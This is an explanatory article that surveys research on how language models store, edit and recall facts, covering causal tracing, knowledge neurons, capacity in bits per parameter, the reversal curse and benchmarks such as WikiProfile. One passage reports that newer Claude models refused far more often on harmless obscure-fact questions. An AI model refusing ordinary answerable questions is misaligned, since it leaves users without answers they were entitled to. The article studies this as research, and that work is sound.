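$$\text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention output recovered only 1.6.

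The last token of the name is a natural place for recall in a model that works left to right, because it is the first position where the whole name is available. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also brought back the answer, which is unsurprising because the network has almost finished computing it there.

The layers above an activation might do nothing important with the information it carries. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored activations while fixing the feed-forward layers at the same token at their noisy outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while the effect of restoring higher layers changed little. Fixing attention at its noisy outputs did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network turn a representation of the name into facts about what it names.

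Causal tracing identifies a region of the network more than an exact location. A single feed-forward layer usually contributes too little to recover the answer, so researchers restore a group of neighbouring layers, often ten at a time.

### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how information moves from the subject of a sentence to the answer. The experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Each model was tested on about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple".

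In the early layers, the feed-forward layers add information about the company to the vector at the end of its name. The words "is owned by" come later and cannot affect this vector, so these layers add the same information whatever the question is. The researchers converted such vectors into scores for the words in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the intermediate and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words at this position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

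Meanwhile, attention brings information about the ownership relation to the prompt's last token, "by". In later layers, attention uses the vector at "by" to extract "Apple" from the vector for Beats Music. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention from the last token to other parts of the sentence, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%. The effect of blocking the subject peaked at later layers than the effect of blocking the other words.

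This last step involves a lot of selection. In the subject's vector, the right answer ranked about 1,000th in the vocabulary on average, and attention moved it to the top. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 sentences, the right answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

Some facts also seem to be stored in attention itself. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject directly to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues had described attention as only copying information that the feed-forward layers had recalled. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that converting weights and vectors into words is approximate, but the blocking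 experiments do not depend on this conversion.

### Does the location show where to edit?

If a layer stores a fact, changing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to support their account, by writing new facts into the middle layers that tracing had identified. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the reasoning one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited nine different layers in turn to try to replace each fact with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The usual editing methods edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

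The edits worked regardless of how strong the tracing effect was. The researchers scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. The strength of the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variation in success. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

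These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the difference between layers probably comes from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

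One possible explanation is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute, even if the original fact came from those others. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they find this puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

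A successful edit therefore does not prove that the original fact was stored at the edited layer. This weakens part of the case for the middle layers, but not the tracing results, which concern where information passes during recall. It also helps people trying to control a model, because they can change what the model states about a subject without first finding where the old answer was stored.

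### Neurons and wordings

Some researchers have made a more precise claim about location, that each fact depends on a few "knowledge neurons". They find these neurons by calculating how much each one contributes to the right answer. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives the standard formula. If $F(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is $w$, and the activation rises from a baseline $w'$ to its actual value $\bar w$, the neuron's score is

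$$\text{Attr}=(\bar w-w')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(w'+\alpha(\bar w-w')\big)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the small changes in probability along the way. Neurons that score above a chosen threshold count as knowledge neurons for that question.

If these neurons store the fact, they should turn up again when someone rewords the question. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) pooled the neurons found for all the wordings of a question and calculated what share appeared for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, a model with 8 billion weights, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' threshold for consistency under all three attribution methods. The share averaged about 3% for these facts and only 16–19% for the facts that counted as consistent.

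The researchers then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the knowledge neurons to zero. When they used the neurons found for one wording, the erasure rarely carried over to other wordings of an inconsistent fact, scoring 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Zeroing the weights of the neurons found for every wording raised the score to 0.40 but damaged the model. The score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, more than doubled.

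Chen and colleagues conclude that which knowledge neurons are active depends more on the question than on the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. This is strong evidence against the idea that a small, fixed set of neurons holds each fact. It is weaker evidence against the matrix memory, where the whole pattern of activations is the key and two different patterns can return the same value. Some of the variation in neurons between wordings may also arise after the model has looked up the subject. If two wordings are identical through the end of the subject's name, the activations up to that point are identical too, so any difference in neurons must come from later in the sentence.

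The neuron may be the wrong unit for studying where facts are kept. One alternative is the "feature", which is found by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large stock. *The Knowledge Microscope* argues that features are better than neurons for analysing knowledge. A later study, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found that the feed-forward layers' own keys and values were nearly as easy to interpret, so the advantage of features may be modest.

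### Why facts would share neurons

There is a theoretical reason to expect facts to share neurons, because one fact per neuron would waste much of a layer's capacity. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, showed how a feed-forward layer can store facts more efficiently by letting them overlap. ("MLP", for multi-layer perceptron, is another name for a feed-forward layer.) Their starting point is the Hebbian memory, which multiplies each fact's value by its key and adds up the results. For Adam and Conti, this gives

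$$v_1k_1^{\top}+v_2k_2^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The look-up for Adam now returns (1, 0.6). "Paris" still scores highest, but its margin is 0.4, down from 1 with the earlier matrix. Garcia and colleagues call the contribution of the right fact the signal and the contribution of the others cross-talk. Here the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.6. Whitening, a correction for the overlap between keys, removes the cross-talk. Applying it to this matrix gives exactly the matrix $W$ above. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any feed-forward layer of the usual form is equivalent to a whitened Hebbian memory. Because the proof covers every such layer, it cannot show which facts a particular trained model holds or how it came to store them.

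The size of the margin matters because a memory inside a transformer gets its keys from attention, which delivers them with some noise. Garcia and colleagues tested this by inserting a ready-made memory into a small transformer, which had to find a key among meaningless tokens and return its value. The memory answered every exact key correctly once the smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer could not use it reliably until the margin was larger. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a simplified transformer that had no residual connections, the paths that carry each vector past a layer unchanged. This work shows that overlapping storage can support recall, but it doesn't establish that large trained models learn the same design.

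### Models that do not work from left to right

Meng, Hase and their colleagues traced only models trained to predict the next token, so the storage pattern might result from that training. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined masked diffusion models, which are trained on text with a random share of the tokens hidden and learn to restore them using the words on both sides. These models write an answer by filling in a row of blanks over several steps, often starting with their most confident predictions.

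Park and Jo compared the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with next-token models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. In all four, causal tracing pointed to the feed-forward layers in the early to middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. Calculating how sensitive the answer is to each layer's output gave similar results, as did switching off groups of layers. Edits to the masked diffusion models also worked best at that token.

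This match is surprising because every position in a masked diffusion model has access to the whole name, and nothing obvious makes the name's last token special. The best evidence comes from LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch, whereas Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited its storage pattern. The result suggests that storing facts this way is not unique to next-token prediction, although all four models are transformers and all learned by predicting missing text.

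Recall was spread more widely in the masked diffusion models. Park and Jo compared each pair of models on facts that both gave with similar confidence. The peak tracing effect in LLaDA was 18–57% of that in LLaMA-3, and the peak in Dream was 41–72% of that in Qwen2.5.

A larger difference appeared when the new answer was several tokens long. This problem is hard to see in the most common test of editing, because nearly all its answers are a single token. Park and Jo therefore used another set of facts, with 200 for each answer length, and measured how often the edited model gave the new answer.

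| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 (next-token) | LLaDA (masked diffusion) | Qwen2.5 (next-token) | Dream (masked diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

The cause was how the researchers had prepared the edits. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", for example, they adjusted the model so that it predicted both words when both were blank. In use, the model fills in one word first and then predicts the other from a half-finished answer, which the edit had not covered. In cases where LLaDA had predicted every token correctly when all were blank, revealing one correct token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong 33–53% of the time.

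Park and Jo then also used half-finished answers to prepare the edits, but kept the same layers. For four-token answers, success rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream.

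## How many facts fit in a model, and which ones get in?

Facts can share weights without much interference, but only up to a limit. To find that limit, researchers measure facts in bits, which put a date of birth and an employer on the same scale. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and choosing among $D$ of them takes $\log_2 D$ bits.

### Counting facts in bits

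Nobody knows how many facts a body of real text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got around this by inventing people. A program gave each person a unique name and picked the other details at random from lists of known length:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
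| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also gave the city where the person worked, but this was always the city of the employer's headquarters, so it added no bits. The program had 50 sentence templates for each detail and shuffled the sentences, so a model was almost never trained on the same text twice. One biography began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Because the other details were random, a model could not infer them from one another or from general knowledge.

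A model often knows a detail only partly. If it gives the right value a probability of $p$, its knowledge of that detail in bits is

$$\log_2 D-\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

The second term is the model's loss on the detail, calculated with base-2 logarithms. A model that gives all 263 employers the same probability stores 0 bits about where Anya works, and one that gives the right employer a probability of 50% stores 7.04 of the 8.04 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts for the whole population, plus a smaller amount for the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

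### About two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on text about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in the training text, storage peaked at slightly over 2 bits per parameter regardless of the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3 bits.

To check that the models could use what they had stored, the researchers trained them further on questions about half the people, then asked about the other half. The models answered most of these questions correctly, though accuracy dropped somewhat in models filled to the limit. This success depended on the variety of the biographies, since a model can store a fact and still fail to state it when asked.

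The models stored facts fairly densely. Each weight used 16 bits, but rounding the weights to 8 bits after training lost almost no knowledge, so about a quarter of the remaining bits held usable facts. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without any feed-forward layers also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 repetitions, so attention layers can store facts too. More computation does not seem to increase capacity. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) passed text through the same layers several times and again measured about 2 bits per parameter, though the looped models were better at combining the facts they held.

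At about 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds about 14 billion bits. Each invented person takes 47.6 bits, excluding the name, so the model has room for roughly 290 million of them. This estimate assumes ideal training and extrapolates to a model 14 times larger than the largest in the main experiments. The sample biography has 54 words, so stating every fact 1,000 times for 290 million people would take about 16 trillion words.

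Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They put the length of these texts at 20.5 billion words, so the estimate assumes that an average word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge. That is plausible, because most words in a sentence state no new fact, but nobody has measured it.

### Why another test gives 3.6 bits

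Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They then calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings using the model's predictions. This saving grew as they added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

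This test counts every memorised bit, whether or not it could help answer a question, and the random strings it uses contain no facts. A model trained on the biographies has to attach a date to a name, recognise both in many different sentences and produce the date after wording it has not seen before, and it presumably uses some of its weights to do this. The two studies also trained their models differently, so the kind of data may not account for the whole gap. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels in a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, which shows how much the set-up matters.

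Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorized the individual passages of small datasets. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to rely more on patterns that many passages share. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen.

Commercial models are far past this point. Morris and colleagues cite a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text (about 7 terabytes). At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or one bit for every 520 tokens. Much of the text is repetitive or predictable, but training still has to discard a great deal of detail.

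### How a model acquires a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model with 44 million parameters learned facts from similar invented biographies during training. They tested it on each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences.

Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned which values occur and how often, such as how common each employer is, but nothing about individuals. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the model began to learn which details belonged to whom.

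During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer is needed. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns taken from one that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Their explanation is that until attention connects the answer to the name, an error in the answer gives training little information about which weights to change at the name.

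Storing facts this way had two side effects. As soon as the model had stored facts about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people who weren't in its training data, much as a matrix memory returns a value for a composer it has never stored. Further training on new people also quickly damaged the facts it had stored about the earlier ones.

When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the plateau was shorter, because the model could develop its attention patterns on the frequent ones. But it then learned the rare people more slowly. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that repetition mattered. When they cut the number of times each fact appeared from 1,000 to 100, peak storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

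### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how many parameters their models have. If each parameter holds a limited amount of knowledge, the facts a model knows should give some indication of its size. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published estimates on this basis in April 2026. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions that a model cannot answer by reasoning, such as when an obscure museum was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven levels of obscurity, and the last level contains those that none of the models could answer.

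In a revised version of the study, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. The line can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

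Using the line to estimate a model's size from its score magnifies small errors. At this slope, a score 5 points too high doubles the estimate. The April version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. An independent check, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), found two faults. First, the scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised negative averages to zero, contrary to what the paper stated. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line and inflated the size estimates for high scorers. Second, 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One was when Oxford was founded, although teaching there began long before the university received its charter.

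Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC did not trust this figure either, and took the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for such models. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision no longer deducts points for wrong answers and gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even this range may be too narrow, because very few of the models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more.

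How often a model refuses to answer also affects its score. Claude Opus 4.8's estimated size was less than a fifth of Opus 4.6's, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, the refusal rate on one of the harder levels rose from 15% to 85%. Letting models think before answering raised their scores by 2.3 points on average, and by 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a model can fail to give an answer even when it has stored the fact.

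Another of the study's results is much more secure. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew hardly any more of these facts than older ones of the same size, with a gain of 0.13 points a month that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the finding about facts in the April data by controlling for the developer and the model family, among other things, but it held up each time. Developers have found ways to make models of the same size reason better, but apparently not to make them remember more of these obscure facts.

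### Repetition and importance

Li describes two studies of earlier models. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. A model therefore has to grow many times larger to improve steadily on them. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, even where retrieval succeeded.

The training loss explains why frequency matters. If a model has learned someone's employer, instead of spreading its probability evenly over 263 possibilities, its loss is about 5.6 lower each time the text mentions the employer. The total reduction is about 5,600 over 1,000 mentions and 17 over three, though the fact takes up the same 8 bits in either case. When capacity is short, storing the fact with 1,000 mentions therefore lowers the loss more. The loss has no term for importance, so a warning about a rare drug reaction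 gets no priority over a footballer's birthday.

Fame only partly predicts which facts a model stores, because each fact about a famous thing needs its own mentions in the training text. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about when they were founded. For obscure ones, with Wikipedia pages in at most five languages, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years. For those with pages in 16 or more languages, models got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. This last group had only 39 questions, but the pattern makes sense, since thousands of texts may mention a bridge without giving its opening date. Models did better on journals' founding years than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns.

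Scientific standing was also a weak predictor. Citation counts and a related measure together explained about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised a computer scientist. Having their name attached to widely used software seemed to help more. Li did not have the models' training data, so inferred the role of repetition from measures like these, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li controlled repetition directly.

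Developers can influence which facts a model stores by choosing its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. When each useful fact was repeated 100 times, the extra text cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. The same amount of extra text about only 1,000 people did no harm, because the model soon learned about them and had nothing more to store. They then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia article. Although the training text didn't explain the token, the reduction in capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

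## Why can a model hold a fact and fail to state it?

A model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 with invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each person had one biography, and the details always came in the same order, from date of birth to employer and place of work. After training on this text, the models predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then trained the models further on questions about half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

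The models had learned every biography, but they answered only 9.7% of these new questions correctly. They did best on dates of birth, at 33%. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times still failed. Varying the biographies made the difference:

| Biographies in the pretraining text | Correct answers to new questions |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, random order | 4.4% |
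| Five per person, new wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording, random order | 70% |
| Five per person, new wording, random order | 96.6% |

When a person's biography always gives the facts in the same order, a model can predict the employer from everything that comes before it. It may learn that a person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta, without learning that Anya works at Meta. A question that gives only her name then leaves out most of the details the model used to predict her employer. If a person has several biographies in different orders, the employer sometimes comes first, so the model has to predict it from the name alone. The order of facts also explains why the model scored better on dates of birth, which came straight after the name in the fixed biographies.

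Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation by training probes to predict a person's employer from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe was right at most about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was nearly 100% accurate before the text had given any of the details.

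Commercial models are unlikely to fail this badly, because they learn from much more varied text. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training text, each with five varied biographies. Accuracy for the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though their own biographies had not changed. The model had apparently learned to attach details to names in general. The extra text had to resemble the biographies; ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not help.

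Mixing questions about half the people into the training text from the start also worked. The model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even when the wording of each biography never varied. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers include more questions and answers in pretraining and rewrite rare but important documents in several ways. A small model can do the rewriting, since it does not need to have stored the facts.

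### The reversal curse

The order of words within a sentence can matter in the same way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In their experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, paired them at random, and trained models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave a model the description and had it supply the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

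Left-to-right training explains this. When the model predicts the film's title, training adjusts its weights so that the title becomes more probable after "Daphne Barrington". When it predicts her name, the title has not yet appeared, so no training step makes her name more probable after the title.

The matrix memory has the same asymmetry. Suppose a layer stores the fact as $M=vk^{\top}$, where the key $k$ stands for Barrington, the value $v$ stands for the film, and both have length 1. The look-up $Mk$ returns $v$. Recovering $k$ from $v$ would require multiplying by the transpose, since $M^{\top}v=k$, and the network never does this when it processes text.

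If this explanation is right, models trained in other ways should fail less often on reversed tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, a next-token predictor, with GLM, which learned to fill in missing passages using the text on both sides. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Further training with a modified method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

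A model that sees the text on both sides of a word can still fail to state some facts it was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-like model on their set of biographies, and it could answer questions about dates of birth and subjects studied but struggled with the other details. When the hidden word was part of a city such as "Bellevue, WA", the model had learned to predict it more from the neighbouring word than from the person's name.

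More training text does not necessarily help with the reversal curse either. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute its persistence to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare. Even in trillions of tokens, many rare facts may appear in only one direction. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions.

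### Early tests of wording

Another early concern was that a model's answer depended on the wording of the question. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations to test whether models gave the same answer when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. All the models they tested were poor at staying consistent, although the results varied a lot between relations.

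*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the test extended LAMA and measured consistency only for relations with one correct answer. A model that changed its answer therefore could not have been switching between two correct ones.

### Encoding and recall in current models

These experiments used small models, invented facts or both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, separates facts a model has not stored from those it has stored but cannot state when asked.

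One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test for encoding, the researchers gave a model the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name. To test for recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist's name, one in wording close to the article's and one in more natural wording. The other two reversed the fact and asked for the band.

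Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. If $c_q$ of the answers to question $q$ were correct and $i_q$ incorrect, the question's grade was

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

A fact $f$ was encoded if the grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tests, $E_f$. The model knew the fact if the grade was above 0.5 on all four questions, $Q_f$:

$$\text{encoded: }\exists q\in E_f,\ g(q)>0.5\qquad\text{known: }\forall q\in Q_f,\ g(q)>0.5$$

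The models took the passage tests with thinking turned off, so that they could not reason their way to the answer. They answered the four questions both with and without thinking. The table gives the results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
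| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The strongest models in the study encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. GPT-5.2 had encoded more than 70% of the facts that it could not state even with thinking.

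Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%.

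In the Gemma family, larger models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of them. The largest model encoded more than five times as many facts as the smallest, and the share of encoded facts recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall. The share of facts that were encoded but not recalled did rise, from 13% in the smallest model to about 32% in the largest, but the largest model had many more encoded facts to recall.

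### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues ranked facts by how often their Wikipedia pages were viewed, then compared the bottom fifth (rare facts) with the top fifth (popular facts). Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. The researchers conclude that recall is now the main difficulty with rare facts in the strongest models, whereas earlier work had blamed limited capacity.

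Requiring a model to pass all four questions probably exaggerates this contrast. If the four results were independent, pass rates per question of 89% for rare facts and 96% for popular ones would produce those recall figures. Rare facts are still harder to recall, but the difference on a single question may be much smaller than 21 points.

Reversed questions were harder for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap was 9 points for GPT-5, far from the complete failure that Berglund and colleagues found. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that "reversed" here refers only to the order in the Wikipedia article, and other texts may give the same fact the other way round.

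The disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared when the models were given four possible answers. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to produce the answer.

But a model with one-way storage could also pass this test. If the options include Love and Money, the model can check whether Bobby Paterson is stored under that name. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it can recall the band from the bassist's name.

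The wording of the question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, after correction for the number of tests. The tests compared wording close to the article's with natural wording for each model, with and without thinking. This contrasts with the early results from Elazar and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. WikiProfile compared overall success rates, which would match even if a model could answer some questions only in the first wording and equally many others only in the second. The tests show that natural wording is no harder overall, but a model could still fail a particular question because of its phrasing.

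### Could the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test includes a passage of about 100 words, which a model might use to work out an answer it has not stored. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject answers that were easy to guess. For example, the instructions include a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, which makes "South Africa" easy to guess. After further checks, the procedure kept only about 36% of the candidate answers.

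The small models offer some evidence that this worked. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters passed the encoding test for only 14.3% of the facts, so the passage and basic English are usually not enough to pass. But a larger model can make better guesses because it knows more about the world. Some guessable answers may also remain. The instructions call "tennis player" an excellent choice after words introducing Liam Broady as a British professional, though only a few sports are likely to follow.

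The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required grade was raised from above 0.5 to above 0.99. This makes lucky guesses unlikely but doesn't rule out confident ones, so the 95–98% figure is probably a little too high. A useful check would be to repeat the test with articles about events after a model's training ended, which it could complete only by guessing.

WikiProfile also covers only facts that take a single step to state, and only those from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritize in training. Its rare facts come from little-read pages, but Wikipedia as a whole is widely copied. For facts as obscure as those in Li's hardest questions, the main problem may still be that the model hasn't stored them.

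### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps models answer even questions that need no step-by-step reasoning, such as where the band Oasis played its first concert. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This is better evidence of a recall problem than the gap between the two definitions, because the weights are the same with and without thinking. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

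Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues investigated the cause in *Thinking to Recall* (March 2026), using three models that can run with thinking on or off. They took two sets of 1,000 difficult questions, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, and drew up to 100 answers to each question. Thinking made it more likely that at least one answer was right, however many they drew. Questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning gained no more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts was probably not the main benefit.

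Thinking before answering can help a model state a fact it holds, partly because it adds computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it outputs a token. Each additional token gives it another pass through those layers, and attention can use the results whatever the words are. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase only once helped less, so switching thinking on does not explain the whole improvement.

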